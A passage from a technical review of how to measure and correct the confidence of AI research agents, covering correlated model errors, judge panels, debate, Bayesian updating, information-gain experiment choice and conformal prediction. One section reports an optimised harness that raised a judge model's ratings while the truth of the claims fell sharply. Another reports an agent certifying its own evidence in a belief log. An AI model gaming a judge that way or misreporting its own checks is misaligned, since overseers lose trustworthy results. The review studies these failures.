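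*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a variant in which the evaluator measures the probability that the second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer, and treats a low probability as a warning that the answer may be wrong. The second model doesn't write its own answer, but the evaluator needs access to its token probabilities.

### How much ten runs are worth

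Suppose M runs estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has M terms of σ² and M(M − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging ten runs cuts the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.6, averaging ten runs cuts it only to 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of its original value, which is equivalent to averaging 1/0.64 = 1.56 independent runs. A hundred runs are equivalent to 1.66 independent runs, and the limit for any number of runs is 1/0.6 = 1.67.

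A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for strong models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. That figure leaves out every question that at least one model got right, so it isn't ρ. A closer estimate of ρ comes from another of their tests, in which twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Each model's error was the difference between its rating and a human's. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. Mistaken human ratings may account for some of this correlation, because each one shifts every model's error in the same direction.

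*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) later applied the formula to panels of judge models. The last column of the table shows how many independent models each panel is equivalent to.

| Source | Models | Task | Mean error correlation | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 20 models from five companies | Rating résumés | about 0.65 | 1.5 of 20 |
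| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Picking the better of two responses | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same three | The same, on a safety dataset | 0.60 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Kohli | Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | Picking the better of two responses | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |

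None of these tasks is a research project, so the correlation between full research runs could be higher or lower.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Accuracy seems to matter more, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after accounting for company and other shared features.

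Weaker models' errors are more independent but also more frequent. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the number of independent models the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. On general responses, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did better than the three-model panel (71.3% against 68.0%).

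Correlated errors make unanimous agreement much less reassuring. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The best single model matched or beat the majority vote on every dataset, and more sophisticated ways of combining votes barely helped. Ambiguous sentences were part of the problem, but even where at least 80% of human annotators agreed on the answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Agreement was even more misleading in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment, where most of the three models' shared predictions were wrong.

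An evaluator can measure ρ for their own ensemble by running every member on claims with known outcomes, recording 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, and averaging the correlations between pairs of members. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 items.

### Repeated analyses of the same data

Independent research runs can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models' data analyses gave different results even with the same prompt and settings. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents with different models and instructions tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets and often disagreed about whether the data supported it. Careless work doesn't seem to be the main reason, since *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that 86% of these analyses passed an independent AI review and that their results varied about as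 much as those of human research teams.

A single choice often causes most of the disagreement between agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents analysed the same trading records from the New York Stock Exchange. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. For some hypotheses, one such choice explained up to 95% of the variance between the agents' estimates.

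Both findings about volume can be true, because the average price of a traded share can rise. They disagree because the question was ambiguous, and averaging the estimates would not give a correct answer to either version of it. Before averaging, an evaluator should check whether the estimates form clusters and, if so, find the analytical choice that separates them.

Repeating runs with one model can hide these choices. Of the 150 agents, 100 were built on Claude Sonnet and 50 on Claude Opus. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows whether one price change predicts the next. Every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long periods. Someone who ran only the Opus agents would have seen no disagreement about which measure to use. Some choices that human researchers make never appeared with either model.

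*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found similarly narrow results when agents reanalysed a well-known dataset on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The answer was yes in 86% of the agents' analyses and 76% of the human ones. The agents' conclusions fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were spread more evenly.

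### Merging runs into a consensus

The research organisation FutureHouse built repeated analysis into Robin, a system that proposes drugs for a disease and analyses the experiments that humans then run. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, can analyse the same data in ten separate runs, and a meta-analysis then merges the results (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). The team used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In one experiment, they treated retinal cells with a candidate drug and measured which genes became more or less active. Eight Finch runs analysed the measurements, and the consensus reported how many runs had found each gene to be affected.

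This kind of consensus removes results that appear in only one or two runs, such as those caused by an unusual filter or a random coding slip. However, agreement among runs doesn't show that they were right. In a later experiment, Finch found that the drug ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of particles 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found that the drug worked, but their estimates differ more than fourfold. The human analyst also subtracted a background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that signal as minimal, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

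A meta-analysis normally combines studies with separate data, so the sampling error shrinks as studies are added. Repeated runs all use the same data, so adding runs doesn't reduce the sampling error they share. Suppose ten runs each report a standard error of 0.5, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 because the runs made different analysis choices. Treating them as ten separate studies would give a standard error of about 0.5/√10 = 0.16. If any of the ten analyses could be the right one, a better figure is √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64, four times as large.

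### Pooling probabilities

When several models each give a probability for the same claim, the evaluator can average them. If three models give 60%, 70% and 95%, the pooled forecast is 75%. If the claim is true, the three Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025, which average 0.084, while the pooled forecast scores 0.0625. The difference of about 0.022 is the variance of the three forecasts.

The pooled forecast's Brier score always equals the average of the members' scores minus the variance of their forecasts. Pooling therefore never does worse than the average member, but it gains nothing when the members agree and can still do worse than the best one. If all the models are overconfident, the pooled forecast usually will be too, so recalibration should come after pooling.

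*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) pooled probabilities in this way to test whether an agent's hypotheses were true more often than other models expected. Agents made claims about two machine-learning benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, which come with tables of results for every possible configuration. Each claim was that a particular change to a configuration has a larger (or smaller) effect when some condition holds. The tables show whether each claim is true, so the test needed no judge model. On NAS-Bench-201, only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims are true.

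A panel of Claude models gave every possible claim a probability without seeing the tables. Yang and Shi averaged the probabilities, leaving out the model that had proposed the claims, and recalibrated the average with a method similar to Platt scaling. They then calculated each run's "excess truth", the number of true claims minus the sum of the panel's probabilities. A true claim that the panel gave 30% adds 0.7, and a false claim that it gave 90% subtracts 0.9.

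When Claude Sonnet proposed ten claims directly, its excess truth on NAS-Bench-201 was 1.10 per run. It rose to 2.87 when Sonnet first drafted 30 claims and was then asked, in a separate step, to choose ten that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to put below 50%. The share of true claims also rose slightly, from 79% to 83%. Choosing ten at random from the same drafts gave an excess truth of 1.32, so most of the gain came from the selection, not from drafting more claims.

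The gain is uncertain because the same few claims came up in many runs. Its 90% interval is 1.30 to 2.25 when only variation between runs is counted, but 0.38 to 3.30 when the choice of claims is counted as well. When Yang and Shi replaced the panel's probabilities with those Sonnet had given without seeing the tables, the gain was no longer significant after allowing for the choice of claims. There is therefore reasonable evidence that the selection step found true claims that other models underrated, but only weak evidence that it found anything beyond what Sonnet already believed. Sonnet also didn't seem to follow the rule as written. It had given 27% of the claims it kept, and 45% of those it rejected, a probability of at least 55%.

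Results like these also depend on which models are on the panel. Yang and Shi tested whether Claude Opus made better claims after reading the results of 100 small experiments. On NAS-Bench-201, Opus gained almost nothing when judged against the other Claude models, but gained significantly once GPT-6 Astra was added to the panel. Astra's probabilities separated true claims from false ones much better (AUROC 0.91) than Sonnet's (0.71) or Haiku's (0.67).

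The same paper shows that optimising for a judge model's opinion, rather than a check against the truth, can make an agent's claims less accurate. An optimiser repeatedly rewrote the agent's harness (the prompts and steps around the model) to raise the judge's ratings for novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but precision (the share of claims that were true) fell by 46–68% across three models and both benchmarks. The rewritten instructions banned the two types of claim that were most often true, because they were considered too obvious to experts.

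A second judge from a different company wouldn't have revealed the problem. It rated the new claims lower for quality but higher for novelty, and the total score it gave didn't fall for any model. Yang and Shi tested only one harness optimised this way, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

### Debate between models

In a debate, models read one another's answers and arguments before answering again. This can increase unwarranted confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), two models argued against each other and estimated their own chances of winning. Only one can win, so well-calibrated estimates should average 50%. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% in the opening round and 83.3% in the closing round, after each model had read the other's case. Having a side to defend may have contributed to the increase, which could be smaller when models are trying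 to agree on an answer.

Cooperative debate of that kind has a mixed record on accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that simple debate often does worse than a majority vote, despite using more computation. If the models are alike and give every opinion the same weight, debate doesn't change the expected share of correct answers. Debate worked better when the models started from more varied answers and when they exchanged calibrated confidence scores. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit of debate came more from combining the answers than from the discussion.

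Exchanging confidence scores helps only if the model with the higher score is more likely to be right. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that this was often not true of raw scores when two models disagreed. Recalibrating the scores didn't reliably improve accuracy, which was sometimes the same or slightly higher without it.

Debate also makes agreement harder to interpret. Once the models have read one another's arguments, a shared conclusion may mean only that one of them was persuasive. An evaluator should record each model's answer and probability before the debate and base the confidence score on those. The debate can still be useful for raising objections to check against the data.

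### Errors that every run shares

Suppose every run has the same error b in addition to its own individual error. The average of their answers is then the true value, plus b, plus the average of the individual errors. Adding runs shrinks only the average of the individual errors. Disagreement between runs doesn't reveal b either, because b moves every answer by the same amount.

Shared training data can cause such an error. If several models learned from the same papers that a gene causes a disease, they may all repeat the claim even after later studies have refuted it. Running the analysis with the gene names hidden, as Zhang and Li did, can show whether the conclusion comes from the data or from what the models learned in training.

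Agents can also make the same error because they use the same dataset. If a laboratory swapped the labels on its treated and untreated samples, ten agents from ten companies could analyse the data flawlessly and all report the effect in the wrong direction. Another analysis of the same data won't catch the error unless it checks the labels, for example by looking at a gene whose response to the treatment is already known. Otherwise someone has to collect new data.

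A flawed protocol can mislead every agent that follows it. Suppose each agent is told to train twenty models, pick the one with the highest accuracy on the test data, and report that accuracy. The reported figure will tend to be too high in every run, because the agent used the same data to choose the model and to score it. Agents that follow the protocol exactly will agree closely despite this error, so the evaluator needs at least one run under a protocol that someone else wrote, with test data that no agent has used.

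## Updating beliefs with Bayesian methods

New evidence can correct an error that every run of an agent shares, but rerunning the agent on the same data can't. For the correction to work, the agent must change its confidence by the amount that Bayes' rule gives.

### One update in numbers

Suppose an agent is considering whether a drug raises the activity of a gene. Its prior is the probability it gives this hypothesis before it sees a new result. A likelihood is the probability of that result under some assumption, and the rule needs two of them, one assuming that the hypothesis is true and one assuming that it is false. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the result. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

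posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the result would appear 80% of the time under a true hypothesis and 20% of the time under a false one, the Bayes factor is 4. Even odds then become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A prior of 10% rises only to 31%.

Statisticians often convert the Bayes factor to a weight of evidence in decibans (dB) by taking ten times the factor's base-10 logarithm. Multiplying the odds by 4 then means adding about 6 dB, and multiplying them by 2 means adding about 3 dB. Evidence against the hypothesis has a negative weight.

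An agent that starts at even odds and counts a result as 6 dB of evidence becomes 80% confident. If it overreacts by a factor of two, the result justified only 3 dB, and the agent should be 67% confident. The error in its odds grows with each such result. After five, the agent has added 30 dB and is 99.9% confident, when the justified 15 dB supports only 97%. It expects to be wrong in one case in 1,000 but is wrong in about one in 33.

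Working in odds also separates the evidence from the prior. An agent can report the Bayes factor alongside its posterior, so that a reader with different prior odds can multiply them by the same factor.

### Hypotheses, weights and measured quantities

A posterior can be a distribution over hypotheses, over a model's weights or over a measured quantity, and each corrects a different kind of overconfidence.

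A posterior over hypotheses assigns probabilities to the agent's claims about the world, such as "this gene causes the disease". It can correct an agent that ignores a contrary result or reacts too strongly to a weak one. Its accuracy is limited by the list of hypotheses and the likelihoods used to compute it.

A posterior over weights is a probability distribution over the numbers inside the language model, given the training data. Computing one for all the weights of a large model is impractical, so researchers usually restrict it to a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to adapt the model to a task. A Bayesian adapter has a probability distribution over those weights instead of one fixed value for each. The Laplace approximation is a common way to get such a distribution after ordinary training. It centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and sets its width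 from the curvature of the training loss. If a small change to a weight raises the loss sharply, the weight's distribution is narrow because few nearby values fit the data well.

To answer a question, the system samples several sets of weights and averages the probabilities they produce. This helps most when a model has been fine-tuned on few examples, since many different weights would fit those examples about equally well. It can't correct a false belief from pretraining, because every sample is built on the same pretrained model. The results an agent collects during a run don't change the weights, so the posterior over weights doesn't show whether the agent has interpreted those results correctly. The method also requires access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models.

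The remaining kind covers measurable quantities, such as the yield of a reaction at each temperature. A surrogate is a statistical model that is quick to run and stands in for the expensive experiment. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the yields at all temperatures as jointly normal, with yields at nearby temperatures strongly correlated. Suppose a chemist expects a yield of 50% at any temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and then measures 70% at one temperature with an error of 2 points. At a nearby temperature, where the correlation is 0.9, the prediction becomes 67% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. At a distant one, where the correlation is 0.1, it becomes 52% and the standard deviation stays at almost 10 points.

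A surrogate like this is a good remedy for overprecision. Its ranges come from the measurements and widen where there are none, whereas an agent asked for a range has to make one up. But the widths depend on the assumed correlation. If the yield collapses suddenly above some temperature, a surrogate that assumes smooth change will give narrow ranges around the wrong values. It also doesn't explain why the yield changes.

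### A test on biological evidence

Most conclusions that a research agent reports are hypotheses, so the key question is how well language models update those. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark called EDB-Bio to measure this. Its 96,000 training hypotheses and 6,000 test hypotheses come from three kinds of published data:

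- drug experiments, where a hypothesis states that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells
- gene knockouts, where it states that a line of cancer cells needs a gene in order to grow
- genetic association studies, where it states that a DNA variant shifts a human trait in a given direction

For each hypothesis, the researchers held back the measurement that tests it directly. They then showed the model up to 16 related results, such as the same drug's effect on the same gene in other cells, mixed with unrelated ones. The model estimated the probability that the hidden measurement would support the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses in each domain were supported, and answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25.

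Igoe and colleagues tested two frontier models and three versions of Ibis0, which is Qwen3, an open-weight model, trained on the benchmark's training hypotheses. They trained two versions with a reward based on the Brier score, one to answer directly and the other to reason in writing first. The third version, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on how the evaluator groups the estimates.

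| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 | not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, untrained | 0.297 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.215 |
| Ibis0, direct answer | 0.193 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.206 |
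| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but both had worse Brier scores than the constant forecast, with 95% intervals entirely above its score of 0.25. Opus 5 beat the constant forecast on genetic associations (0.202), but not on the other two kinds of data.

Platt scaling, fitted separately in each domain, removed most of the overconfidence and brought both frontier models to about the level of the reasoning version of Ibis0. The classifier stayed ahead because it ranked the hypotheses better. Someone with a few hundred known outcomes in the right domain may therefore not need to train a model, but those outcomes won't exist for a new type of experiment.

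### Probabilities too low, updates too large

Igoe and colleagues call the untrained models "underconfident", meaning that the models gave hypotheses too low a probability of being supported. Confidence has a different meaning in the coding and web search results, so this finding does not contradict the overconfidence found there.

A likely reason is that the models start from a prior that is too low for this test. Only about 9% of measurements in the drug data are significant, and in the knockout data, cells need the gene in only 9.7% of gene and cell line pairs. A model that starts from rates like these will give probabilities that are far too low when half of the hypotheses hold. The results by domain fit this explanation. Opus 5's calibration error was 0.33 on drugs and 0.31 on knockouts, but only 0.08 on genetic associations, which come from a catalogue made up almost entirely of significant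 findings. However, telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse, so the prior may not be the only cause.

The coding agents estimated whether a patch from their own model had succeeded, while the models in EDB-Bio judged hypotheses supplied by someone else, so the low probabilities in EDB-Bio don't show that an agent doubts its own work. A model that gives such a hypothesis a 10% chance is 90% sure that it will fail. If half of the hypotheses rated this way turn out to be true, the model was much too sure that they would fail. EDB-Bio shows that models don't always give probabilities that are too high, which qualifies the earlier findings but doesn't refute them.

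The same models also reacted too strongly to individual results. To measure this, the researchers revealed the evidence one result at a time and converted each change in the stated probability to decibans (dB). They then compared hypotheses after an update of a given size with hypotheses that had started from a similar belief and barely moved. If updates of 6 dB correspond to 6 dB higher odds of support, the updates are the right size and the slope is 1. A slope of 0.5 means the updates are twice as large as they should be.

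Every model had a slope below 1. The untrained Qwen3, answering directly, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The frontier models fell between that and the best version of Ibis0. Part of this apparent overreaction is an artefact of random variation, because a model that writes out its probability gives slightly different numbers each time. But the classifier gives the same number every time, and its slope was still only 0.41.

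An agent can start with too low a prior and also overreact to evidence. Suppose half of a set of hypotheses are true, but the agent gives each one a prior of 20%. It then sees a result worth 3 dB of evidence for one of them and treats it as worth 6 dB. It ends at 50% instead of the correct 67%, even though its update was too large. Someone who looked only at the final probability might tell the agent to take evidence more seriously, which would make the overreaction worse.

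### What training fixed and what it didn't transfer

The version of Ibis0 that answers directly had a slope of 0.89, the only slope whose interval included 1. The classifier had the best Brier score, but its updates were poorly sized. An agent that collects evidence in steps and decides after each one whether to continue needs accurate updates as well as an accurate final forecast. Written reasoning helped the untrained Qwen3 but made the trained model slightly worse.

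Training improved the models' forecasts in new domains less than the headline scores suggest. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of that in discrimination. Its Brier score was 0.254 on drugs, 0.234 on knockouts and 0.299 on genetic associations, so it beat the constant forecast in only one of the three. They acknowledge that even the calibration may have transferred only because every domain had the same 50% base rate. In a real research programme, base rates may differ between domains.

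The training and test data also overlapped. For 53% of the test hypotheses on genetic associations, the hidden measurement had appeared during training as evidence for another hypothesis. Removing all the overlapping cases changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005, so memorisation explains little of their lead. Less obviously, one DNA variant's result can nearly reveal a neighbouring variant's, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Igoe and colleagues attribute to such neighbours the classifier's performance on genetic associations before receiving any evidence, when it gave the right answer an average probability of 73%.

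### Choosing the next experiment

Calibrated beliefs can also help an agent decide what to do next. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no hypothesis with probability p is its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. An experiment's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy afterward, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

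Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a 50% probability, and an experiment has two equally likely results, one of which would move the agent to 80% and the other to 20%. Either result would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits. But if the agent overreacts by a factor of two in log-odds, the justified posteriors are 67% and 33%, and the true expected gain is only 0.08 bits. Overreaction makes this experiment look more than three times as informative as it is. An agent that overreacts more to some kinds of evidence than to others can therefore pick the wrong experiments.

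*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2026) uses expected information gain to choose questions, for instance in the game of twenty questions. A language model supplies the candidate questions and the probability of each answer, and the system asks the question with the highest expected gain. Games are an easy setting for this method because the hidden object determines the right answer to most questions. Experimental results are noisier, and their probabilities are harder to state.

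Igoe and colleagues tested the approach on EDB-Bio by hiding the results of 16 candidate experiments and letting a policy choose which to reveal. The information-gain policy used two trained models. A simulator wrote a plausible supportive result and a plausible unsupportive result for each candidate, and the Ibis0 classifier estimated how likely each kind of result was and how much it would shift belief in the main hypothesis. The policy chose the candidate with the highest expected information gain. For comparison, the researchers prompted other models to name the most informative experiment.

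The first experiment chosen by expected gain yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.062 for the best prompted model and 0.023 for random choice. The claim that Ibis0 extracts 2.5 times as much information per experiment as frontier models comes from the ratio of the first two figures. A gain of 0.155 bits is equivalent to moving a probability from 50% to about 73%, and 0.062 bits to moving it from 50% to about 65%.

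The figure applies only to the first experiment, and on the drug data the best policies were tied. The advantage came from calculating the gain explicitly, since Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it simply named an experiment. The researchers measured information with the Ibis0 classifier, which the winning policy had also used to choose experiments. That favours the policy, especially as the classifier overreacts. The probability given to the right answer is a fairer measure. On that measure, the policy needed roughly 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly outperformed a prompted Opus 5.

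### Searching for surprise

An agent that sets its own questions has no single hypothesis to be uncertain about, so it needs another way to choose what to investigate. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian surprise. It prompts a language model to estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true, before and after showing the model the result, and favours lines of inquiry where the estimate changes a lot.

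The standard measure of surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior. For a hypothesis that moves from probability p to q, it is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If a result moves an agent's belief from 90% to 50%, the surprise is 0.74 bits, even though the agent is now less certain and the entropy has risen by 0.53 bits. A result that overturns a settled belief therefore scores well on surprise but poorly on uncertainty removed. The two measures are equal when averaged over all possible results, if the beliefs obey Bayes' rule.

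Surprise depends on the model's beliefs, so a finding can be surprising because the model lacked a well-known fact or updated too far on a small sample. A coding error that reverses the sign of an effect also produces a large surprise. An agent that searches for surprising findings will collect such cases, so its most surprising results need the most checking.

### Making agents record their beliefs

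These calculations require beliefs that someone can inspect, but agents rarely write theirs down. Ríos-García and colleagues found no belief update in most of the traces they sampled. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of rules and tools that makes an agent keep a record of its beliefs.

The agent registers each hypothesis with a prior probability and a written reason for it. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence, and for computations and analyses it must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software rejects any attempt to mark a hypothesis as supported below 80% or as refuted above 20%. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it must shelve it and give a reason, and nothing in the log can be deleted.

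Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model prefers, and why. On one question, they compared it with an agent that planned and replanned its work without the protocol, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, 78% of transitions from a piece of evidence led to a belief update. The agent therefore used the tools, but the experiment didn't test whether its beliefs were calibrated or its conclusions more accurate.

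The record is most useful to an auditor, who can calculate the Bayes factor behind every update. In one run, the agent lowered a hypothesis from 35% to 16%, a weight of −4.5 dB. This means it treated the result as 2.8 times more likely if the hypothesis was false than if it was true. The auditor can then check whether that ratio is plausible, which is more precise than asking whether the agent "considered the evidence".

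The recorded beliefs may be unreliable, because the agent chose its own priors and updates and certified its own evidence. No hypothesis that started above 70% was overturned, so either the agent reserved high priors for good ideas or it did not test its preferred hypotheses hard enough. Hypotheses that merged earlier ones started at 81% on average, above the threshold for "supported". One run ended at 97% for a rule with four parts, each covering a different group of compounds. If the parts are independent and all must be right, each would need a probability above 99% for the whole rule to reach 97%.

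*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that recording beliefs improves results. Its system, EpiCompass, checks every hypothesis against all the experiments so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The language model then divides 100% of its belief among the current hypotheses. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, removing the belief updates lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 67.9% on a test of finding reaction-rate laws, and from 60.9% to 57.7% on a test of finding altered laws of physics. Removing them made almost no difference on a third test, predicting motion in simulated worlds.

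The whole system also compares several candidate hypotheses and reviews the evidence before submitting an answer. With it, the agent recognised a conflict but kept its belief in 9.5% of runs on the altered laws of physics, down from 15.7%. Neither system computes its posteriors with Bayes' rule, so these are tests of keeping explicit beliefs rather than of strict Bayesian updating.

### When the true explanation is not on the list

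Probabilities that must add up to 100% can make a poor explanation look good. Suppose an agent has three equally likely hypotheses and observes a result that had a 1% chance under one of them and 0.1% under each of the others. Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of 83%, even though the result was very unlikely under it.

Adding a catch-all hypothesis of "something else" can change which hypothesis is most probable. If its prior is 10% and the result has a 20% chance under it, its posterior is 85%, and the leading hypothesis drops to 13%. But the 20% is a guess, because an unspecified explanation doesn't predict anything in particular. It is more practical to check how probable the results were under the leading hypothesis, and to distrust the posterior if they were improbable under every hypothesis on the list.

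EpiCompass addresses this by keeping a separate record of observations that no current hypothesis explains and using it to suggest new hypotheses. The benefit so far seems small. The share of runs with errors from exploring too narrow a range of hypotheses fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Yu and colleagues suggest that identifying a gap may not be enough to produce a good idea for filling it.

### Likelihoods that don't fit together

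A likelihood is a prediction of what the agent would see if a given explanation were true. The models that Gogleva and colleagues tested couldn't reliably make these predictions. An exact formula won't help if the model supplies bad likelihoods, so the likelihoods should come from a simulation or a statistical model of the experiment where one exists.

If the probabilities have to come from a language model, an evaluator can at least test whether they are consistent. The prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a 50% probability and a positive result a 50% probability. If it would move to 80% after a positive result and 40% after a negative one, the average is 60%, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.

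Igoe and colleagues ran a different consistency test by showing models a supporting result, a refuting result made by reversing it, and then both together. The weight a model gives the pair should equal the sum of the weights it gives each result separately. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.3 dB and Opus 5 by 1.6 dB. The Ibis0 classifier was off by 4.2 dB, enough to move a belief from 50% to 72%. It also had the best Brier score of any model, so a model can forecast well on average without combining evidence sensibly.

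The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either. When the researchers moved one strong supporting result to different places in a list of ten, the classifier's belief was 1 dB higher if that result came first, enough to move a 50% belief to 56%. For Opus 5, the effect was about a quarter as large and in the opposite direction, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was undetectable. At least on short, tidy lists of results, order seems to matter much less for frontier models than a bad prior or an oversized update. An evaluator worried about order can shuffle the evidence several times and average the log-odds.

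### Counting the same evidence twice

Decibans from separate results can be added only if the results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose two agents analyse the same dataset and each finds 6 dB of evidence for a hypothesis. Adding them gives 12 dB, which would raise the probability from 50% to 94%. If the second analysis merely repeats the first, the correct total is still 6 dB, which raises it to only 80%.

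This overcounting grows with the number of runs. Ten results of 6 dB each add up to 60 dB, or odds of a million to one, if they are treated as independent. But if their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the ten runs are worth only about 1.6 independent ones, so the evidence is closer to 9 dB, or a probability of 90%. Papers that reuse the same public dataset can be correlated too, as can measurements of neighbouring DNA variants.

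After updating on one result, an agent should weigh a second by how much more likely it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given the first result. This ratio, the Bayes factor, is usually close to 1 when the second result comes from another analysis of the same data. Agents are unlikely to estimate it well, so a safer, rough rule is to group results by the data they rest on before updating and use one Bayes factor for each group. Evidence should also be counted only once when an agent merges two hypotheses. If it already raised the merged hypothesis's prior, it shouldn't raise the posterior again.

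## Building conformal prediction sets and intervals

Conformal prediction does not require the priors and likelihoods that Bayesian updating depends on, which language models often get wrong. The evaluator takes any confidence score, calculates it for past cases with known answers, and uses the results to build a prediction set. This is a set or range of answers designed to contain the true one with a chosen probability. For example, an agent unsure which of four mechanisms explains a result might return two of them. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer.

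Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. Most work on language models builds on a simple version called split conformal prediction.

### The procedure

Suppose an agent gives a probability to each possible answer, and the evaluator wants sets that contain the true answer at least 90% of the time. The permitted error rate, α, is then 0.1. The evaluator works through these steps:

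1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave the answer.
2. Collect a calibration set of n cases with known answers that played no part in training the agent or designing the score. Compute the score of the true answer in each case.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
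4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose that score is 0.80. On a new question, the agent gives four mechanisms 60%, 22%, 15% and 3%, so their scores are 0.40, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.97. The set contains the first two mechanisms because their scores are below the threshold. If the agent had given one mechanism 95%, the set would contain only that one, and if it had given each 25%, the set would contain all four.

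### Why the sets contain the true answer

Conformal prediction sets contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, for any model and any score. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but questions that an agent chooses for itself may not.

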